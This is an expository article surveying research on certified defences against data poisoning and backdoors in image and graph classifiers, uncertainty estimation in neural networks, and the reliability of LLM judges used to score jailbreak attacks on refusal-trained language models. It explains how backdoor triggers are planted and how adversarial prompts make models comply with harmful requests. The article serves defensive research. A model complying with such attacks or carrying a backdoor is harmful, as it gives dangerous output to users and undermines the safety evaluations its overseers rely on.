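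On CIFAR-10, with networks strongly regularised to limit the influence of individual examples, using 10 parts certified half of the correct predictions against 219 flips. With 1,000 parts, the number fell to 173. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, using more parts instead strengthened the guarantee. The calculation is slow, taking 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 parts and almost two minutes with 500. The strongest results again assume infinite width.

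The same study raises doubts about splitting the data. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a single model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best vote had fallen to zero. For models that are already robust, splitting may mainly make the proof easier while losing some of the robustness. But a single model needs its own exact certificate, and nobody has an efficient one for ordinary networks.

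### Why graphs have too little to split

On graphs, the rule that assigns items to parts can use node attributes if the attacker cannot change them. Gosch and colleagues assign each label by its node's attributes, and each edge by the attributes of its two endpoints. Adding or deleting an edge then affects one classifier, and moving an edge counts as two changes.

The proof extends easily to graphs, but the classifiers become very poor. If 40% of the papers in Cora-ML have training labels, splitting them into 281 parts leaves an average of four labels per part for seven classes, and the certificate could still cover at most 140 flips. With only 80 parts, a vote of GCNs classified about 40% of the test papers correctly, compared with 79% for one GCN trained on all the labels.

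Splitting the edges causes a different problem, because beyond about 50 parts the papers in each part have almost no connections left and a GCN does no better than a network that ignores edges. Poisoned edges cannot affect such a network, so a certificate against them is useful only if its certified accuracy exceeds that network's accuracy. The table shows how little it can do so on the four citation networks in the main experiments.

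| | Training labels | Edges | Accuracy ignoring edges | Accuracy of an ordinary GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 843 | 7,981 | 74% | 79% |
| Citeseer | 633 | 3,668 | 70% | 67% |
| Cora | 812 | 5,069 | 68% | 76% |
| PubMed | 5,915 | 44,324 | 73% | 84% |

Even without an attack, the GCN did worse on Citeseer than the network that ignores edges. APPNP, a GNN that spreads predictions by personalised PageRank, did better than both on all four graphs, with 72% on Citeseer and 87% on PubMed.

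### Filling the gaps with artificial labels and edges

Gosch and colleagues make up for the shortage of labels in each part with a method called ST-GPA (Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation). If the attacker can flip labels, each part keeps the whole graph but only its own share of the labels. The method spreads these labels along the edges and gives a pseudo-label to the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class. It then trains a GNN on the enlarged set, adds that network's most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels and trains the final classifier. Label spreading comes first because it requires no training, whereas ten real labels are too few to train a good GNN. On Cora-ML, a part with about ten real labels can gain up to 700 pseudo-labels. Many may be wrong, which lowers accuracy, but the proof still holds because each part's pseudo-labels depend only on its own real labels.

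With these additions, accuracy on clean data rose to between 70% and 80% in most cases. The certified accuracy of NodeFormer, a graph transformer, rose from 20% to over 70% on Cora-ML with 40 parts, which limits any certificate to 20 flips. The researchers also compared ST-GPA with LabelCert on a two-class version of Cora-ML small enough for LabelCert to handle. When the attacker could flip 5% of the labels, certified accuracy was 66.5% for ST-GPA and 68.7% for LabelCert. At 10%, it was 36.2% for ST-GPA and 32.6% for LabelCert. However, there were only 20 to 40 labels in total, so 5% means one or two flips, and ST-GPA's result at that budget varied by almost 18 percentage points between runs. ST-GPA has a clearer advantage in scale, since its label certificate also worked on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers.

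To defend against poisoned edges, the method divides the edges among the parts but keeps all the labels in each. A first GNN predicts the class of every node, the method connects pairs of nodes that this GNN confidently places in the same class, and a second GNN learns from the enlarged graph. Gosch and colleagues used 800 parts for Cora-ML, which leaves about ten real edges in each, and added up to twenty times as many artificial edges as the original graph contains. The classifiers therefore learn from graphs whose edges are almost all artificial and mainly reflect the papers' words and the known labels.

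This limits how much the real edges can contribute. When the edges were split, ST-GPA's accuracy on clean data was around 76%, not far above the 68% to 74% of networks that ignore edges. Its certified accuracy still stayed above that baseline over a range of budgets, whereas the vote from simply splitting the edges on Cora-ML started below the baseline. Guarantees against both flipped labels and poisoned edges were weaker. They worked on PubMed with 200 or more parts, but the smaller graphs allowed only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions on them were guaranteed against even one change.

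ST-GPA also depends on homophily. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges do. Adding artificial edges takes a lot of computation on large graphs, so the edge certificate, unlike the label certificate, does not scale to ogbn-arxiv.

It is unclear how much the edge certificates understate the vote's robustness. Gosch and colleagues tried an attack designed for a single GCN, and it barely reduced the vote's accuracy. Non-adaptive tests like this had made several earlier defences look strong. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and say that nobody has yet found a way to attack such a vote directly, since the attacker would have to account for the training of hundreds of networks.

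### A dispute over an earlier graph certificate

Li and colleagues had already applied splitting and voting to GNNs in PGNNCert, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They assume an attacker who can change edges, nodes and node attributes arbitrarily, but not labels. Gosch and colleagues call the resulting guarantees against poisoned edges vacuous. They ran the published code on the original data splits, and on every dataset its certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy of a network that ignores edges.

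The criticism is sound for attacks on edges alone, but weaker when the attacker can also change attributes, since ignoring the edges doesn't protect against that. Gosch and colleagues separately object that PGNNCert's guarantee for attributes applies only to classifying whole graphs, not single nodes. They used just 60 parts for PGNNCert in their comparison because its code ran out of memory with more. ST-GPA with 60 parts still beat the baseline, but only for very small budgets.

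ST-GPA's threat model excludes attackers who add new nodes, such as fake accounts. Lai and colleagues addressed this case in 2024 with randomised smoothing.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model reacts to a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. The attacker later adds this trigger to a test input. A certificate against backdoor attacks must therefore cover changes to both the training data and the test input.

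One approach uses differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. Differentially private training limits how much each example can affect a weight update and adds random noise, so a few poisoned examples can shift the probabilities of the model's predictions only by a limited amount. Saxena, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2026) connected the mathematics of privacy with the statistical tests behind smoothing certificates, which allows guarantees to be calculated efficiently for training with many noisy steps.

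In October, Rose and Oprea (2026) published a more general framework in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. It describes an attacker by four limits: how many training examples they can change, how far they can change each example's features, whether they can change its label, and how far they can change the test input. The defence trains thousands of models on small random samples of the data, adding noise to the features and, if needed, to the labels and the test input, then combines the models' predictions by vote.

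An example shows why combining sampling with noise helps. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of 50,000 images and each model learns from 100 images drawn at random. About 37% of the samples contain no poisoned image. Without noise, the attacker could in the worst case control the votes from the other 63%, so even a unanimous result has no guarantee. Now suppose noise is added and the attacker can move each image by at most half the noise's standard deviation. A sample with one poisoned image is then so similar to its clean version that the attack can shift at most 20% of the votes cast on such samples. Across all samples, including those with several poisoned images, the attacker can shift only about 15% of the votes, so a class that wins by 70% to 30% keeps at least 55%.

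The 15% is an f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rose and Oprea can calculate these divergences separately for the sampling and for each kind of noise and then combine them, so a new threat model does not require a new proof. Their method for grouping similar samples extends one that Bojchevski and colleagues, among others, had used for smoothing. It also reproduces the exact certificates of some earlier poisoning defences as special cases.

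When Rose and Oprea tested backdoor attacks on the digits 1 and 7, certified accuracy was still above 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling gave no guarantees beyond 0.5%. However, their method's advantage over sampling alone disappeared quickly as the permitted changes grew, and noise on the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. The experiments cover only images and required training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The framework treats the learning algorithm as a black box, and Rose and Oprea suggest that using knowledge about the algorithm, as EnsembleCert does, could strengthen the guarantees.

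## Uncertainty estimates and the safety scores of language models

Günnemann's group has developed estimates of how far a prediction can be trusted when a model receives an input unlike its training data, such as an X-ray given to a model trained to tell cats from dogs. A certificate against manipulation doesn't help in such cases. Unlike the group's poisoning-proof prediction sets, these estimates come without a guarantee.

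The obvious estimate of a classifier's uncertainty is the probability it already gives. Most classifiers compute this with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each class's score and divides by the total over all classes. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so they cannot show that none of the classes fits. They also depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. In networks built from ReLUs, scores tend to grow in proportion to the input once it is far from the training data. Making such an input ten times larger can therefore turn an uncertain prediction into a nearly certain one.

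### Counting evidence

Someone who has tossed a coin a million times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%. The first person faces only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the outcome. The second also has epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by estimating how much relevant evidence the training data contain.

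The model outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. It has one parameter α_c per class, and these parameters behave like counts of past observations. A neural network, the encoder, first condenses the input into a short list of numbers z. For each class c, a density model then estimates how common such a z is among the training examples of that class. The parameter is

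α_c = 1 + N_c × p(z | c)

where N_c is the number of training examples in the class and p(z | c) is the density. The 1 is the prior, the value that remains when there is no evidence. Dividing α_c by the sum over all classes gives the predicted probability. Suppose there are two classes with 1,000 training examples each:

| Input | Density for A | Density for B | α for A | α for B | Probability of A |
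|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of A | 0.05 | 0.001 | 51 | 2 | 96% |
| Between the classes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 51 | 51 | 50% |
| Far from both | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 50% |

The ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs get the same prediction, but the total evidence is 102 for the ambiguous input and only about 2 for the unfamiliar one. A density must integrate to 1, so raising it around the training data lowers it elsewhere. Earlier models of this type, called Prior Networks, had no such constraint. They needed examples of unfamiliar data during training, and nobody can collect examples of everything a model might encounter.

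On Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per item, the researchers left two of the 11 classes out of training and tested whether Posterior Network's total evidence separated familiar items from unfamiliar ones. It scored 88.7 (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect), while an ensemble of separately trained networks scored 50.6. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar, Posterior Network scored 77.7, and dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off, scored 53.6. Posterior Network's ordinary class probabilities did slightly better than its total evidence on these images, scoring 80.2.

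### Evidence on graphs

In a graph, a node's neighbours also provide evidence. Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, first compute the counts N_c × p(z | c) for every node from its own attributes alone, then average them with the personalised PageRank weights π_v(u):

evidence for class c at node v = Σ_u π_v(u) × (evidence for class c at node u)

If a paper's own words supply a total evidence of 2 with a weight of 0.4, and three neighbours each supply an evidence of 50 with a weight of 0.2, the paper's total rises to 30.8. Stadler and colleagues proved that their model meets three requirements. First, without neighbours, a node's uncertainty depends only on its own attributes and is high if they are unusual. Second, more certain neighbours make a node more certain. Third, neighbours that point to different classes raise a node's aleatoric uncertainty.

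When the researchers left some classes of Cora-ML out of training, the model rated a paper from a missing class as more uncertain than one from a familiar class in 86.3% of pairs, compared with 81.0% without the edges and 50% for guessing. In another test, they replaced the words of some papers with extreme random numbers. The estimate without edges identified all of these papers, while the one with edges did little better than guessing, at 56.5%. Spreading evidence along the edges hid the anomaly because it had largely repaired the prediction. The model still classified 81.5% of the altered papers correctly, while none of the four other methods in the main results for this test exceeded 21%. One of the real papers with the least evidence of its own had an abstract that consisted of a report number and a date.

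Spreading evidence makes sense only under homophily, as Stadler and colleagues acknowledged. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025), Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues studied graphs where most edges join nodes of different classes. Each layer of an ordinary neural network can only preserve or lose information about the right answer, but each layer of a GNN also brings in nodes one step further away, so the information can increase. These nodes mostly repeat what closer ones contributed if the graph is homophilic, but on a heterophilic graph they add different information, which a later layer may lose.

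The new method therefore uses all the layers. After normal training, it joins a node's outputs from every layer into one list and measures the distance to the most similar training nodes. A large distance means high uncertainty. On Roman Empire, a heterophilic dataset, the method scored 76.9 at detecting left-out classes, compared with 64.0 for Graph Posterior Network. Much of that gap probably reflects the underlying classifiers, whose accuracies were 88% and 49%. An ensemble built on the same classifier as the new method scored 76.2. The new method's advantage over the ensemble was clearer for nodes whose attributes the researchers had replaced with realistic noise, where it scored 93.8 and the ensemble 78.2. On the homophilic Cora-ML, the new method scored 80.8 on left-out classes, close to Graph Posterior Network's 81.9 in the same study.

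### Attacks on the estimates

All these scores come from data that nobody had altered to fool the estimate. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on the uncertainty estimates of Posterior Network and three other models that output Dirichlet distributions. The attacks try to make familiar images look unfamiliar to the model, or the reverse, rather than change the predicted class.

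Posterior Network's score for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers fell from 81.8 to 22.4 when an attacker made very small changes to the familiar images. Each image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and the changes had a total size of 0.5, so a typical value changed by about 0.01. The other three models scored no higher than 28.9. Under attacks on the predicted class, high certainty no longer indicated a correct answer, and none of the models could reliably detect the attacks.

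Kopetzki and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to certify whether a model would keep treating an image as familiar or unfamiliar. At the lowest noise level, Posterior Network correctly certified 99% of the house numbers as unfamiliar, but only 24% of the CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar. It wrongly certified 75% of the photographs as unfamiliar. Training with random noise raised the share of photographs correctly certified to 63%, but lowered the share of house numbers correctly certified to 93%. No form of training made any model equally robust on both kinds of image.

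### The dispute over epistemic uncertainty

A more basic objection came from Eyke Hüllermeier, also at MCML, and his co-authors Bengs and Waegeman. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), they argue that minimising a loss does not reward a model for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Data can correct a wrong probability, because a model that assigns 90% to events that happen half the time has a higher loss than one that assigns 50%. But the data contain only outcomes, which don't show how much uncertainty should be attached to the model's probabilities.

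Suppose a coin has landed once on heads and once on tails. A model that is certain the chance of heads is 50% has an average loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69 per toss. A model that considers every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely has an average loss of 1, although its doubt is much more reasonable after two tosses. Complete certainty gives the lower loss for any number of tosses.

Posterior Network's loss has a second term that rewards spread-out distributions:

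loss = average of −ln(probability of the true class) − λ × entropy

The average is over the Dirichlet distribution, and entropy measures how spread out that distribution is. Bengs and colleagues object that the weight λ, which the researcher chooses, determines how uncertain the model appears. They simulated coin tosses with λ = 0.00001, the value that Charpentier and colleagues used, and found that the loss was lowest when the model was completely certain, whether it had seen ten tosses or 100,000. With λ = 10, the loss was lowest when the model was almost completely ignorant after ten tosses and still considerably uncertain after 100,000.

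Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs of this earlier work but reached a similar conclusion. They derived the exact optimum for a family of losses that includes Posterior Network's:

α_c = 1 + (1/λ) × true probability of class c

This formula does not include the number of training examples. With λ = 0.00001, the best distribution for any coin is as narrow as if the model had been trained on 100,000 tosses, whether it was trained on ten or ten million. Shen and colleagues also trained several such models, including Posterior Network, on growing amounts of real data. Accuracy rose, but the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

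The formula assumes that the model can output any α, whereas Posterior Network makes α depend on the number of examples and a density. Charpentier and colleagues had argued that its uncertainty therefore behaves properly as the data grow, but their argument treats the encoder as fixed. In training, the encoder can move examples closer together, which raises the density and lets α move towards the value that minimises the loss. The criticism therefore seems to apply to density-based models too, for data like the training data.

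The objection to the loss is weaker for unfamiliar inputs. The optimum describes inputs that occur in training, whereas Posterior Network relies on its density estimate for inputs far from the training data. When Charpentier and colleagues replaced the disputed loss with an ordinary one on Sensorless Drive, the detection score fell only from 88.7 to 82.6. The 2025 method for heterophilic graphs doesn't use such a loss. Shen and colleagues accept that these models can be useful for detecting unfamiliar data. However, they found no clear advantage from the density on image benchmarks and warn that it may work poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions. Charpentier and colleagues reported that λ made little difference, whereas Shen and colleagues found that smaller values consistently improved detection. The evidence counts may rank inputs by familiarity, but their size does not measure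 how much evidence the model has.

Shen and colleagues propose training many networks on random subsets of the data, then training a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their tests, this improved detection, and the uncertainty fell as the amount of data grew. The drawback is the compute needed to train the extra networks.

### Uncertainty in language models

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so variation in wording is a poor measure of its uncertainty. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann instead compare answers in the form the task requires, such as numbers, lists or sets. Suppose a model answers one numerical question with 10, 11 and 12 over three attempts, and another with 2, 11 and 20. As text, both sets consist of three different answers. If the loss is the squared error,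 the best single answer is 11 in both cases, but the expected loss is 0.67 for the first question and 54 for the second. The paper uses this expected loss, called the Bayes risk, to measure uncertainty.

The best answer may be one the model never gave. TUM reports that the method produces consistently better answers and more meaningful uncertainty estimates than standard methods across a wide range of tasks. It still depends on the spread of the model's own answers, so a model that repeats the same wrong number every time would have an expected loss of zero.

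### How reliable are the judges?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test the refusals with adversarial prompts. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model gives a harmful answer. There are too many answers for people to read, so researchers generally use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Testing only one answer per prompt overstates a model's safety, because a model that refuses once may comply on another attempt.

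Published judges agree closely with people on standard test sets. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial tests differ from those sets in three ways: attacks can produce garbled text unlike the answers used to validate the judges, each tested model has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence. The judges had achieved their good results under easier conditions, as had the graph defences that were tested only against ready-made attacks.

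The audit tested five attacks on four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. The ratings measured compliance, so an answer with faulty instructions could still count as harmful. The researchers checked 90 ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

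Schwinn and colleagues then tested four published judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% to 58% on unaltered requests, depending on which of two models had answered. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful did not solve the problem. For one tested model, another judge ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one in only 48% to 64% of pairs, depending on the attack. Combining the judges didn't help much, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

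These figures make the judges look worse than they would on a full set of answers, because people rated only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save effort, and it removed most of the obvious refusals. People considered 22% of the flagged answers harmful. The selected answers are still the ones that matter most for an attack success rate, because a single flagged answer usually counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a test that collects 100 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

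Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that are harmful changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest. This correction is crude if a test collects many flagged answers per request, since one of them may well be harmful even if most are not. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers instead of stopping at the first.

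They also published two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70% from a baseline the paper gives as both 53% and 57%. This makes comparisons less noisy, but the judges are still wrong on 30% of answers, and a model could do well on it while failing on harms that are harder to recognise. JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly, and is meant for testing new judges. The same answers tend to be hard for different judges. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong.

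The four judges date from 2024, and the audit did not test the strongest current models as judges. It also left out models with special defences, such as a more efficient form of adversarial training for language models that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues introduced in 2024. Defences can change how a model's answers read, which may make them even harder to judge.

### Noise in safety evaluations

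Judges are only one source of error, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues that the group presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. As TUM summarises it, the paper finds problems at every stage: choosing the requests, optimising the attacks, generating the answers and judging them. Small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring can make it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly. With 100 requests, for example, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

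The paper proposes guidelines for reducing noise and bias in future evaluations. It also presents an opposing view, that the present limitations have practical reasons. The group's audit supports this view. Schwinn and colleagues used only a quarter of HarmBench's requests because human ratings are expensive. They excluded proprietary models partly because companies can change or withdraw them without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Submitting harmful requests also often led to account suspensions, which was another reason for the exclusion.
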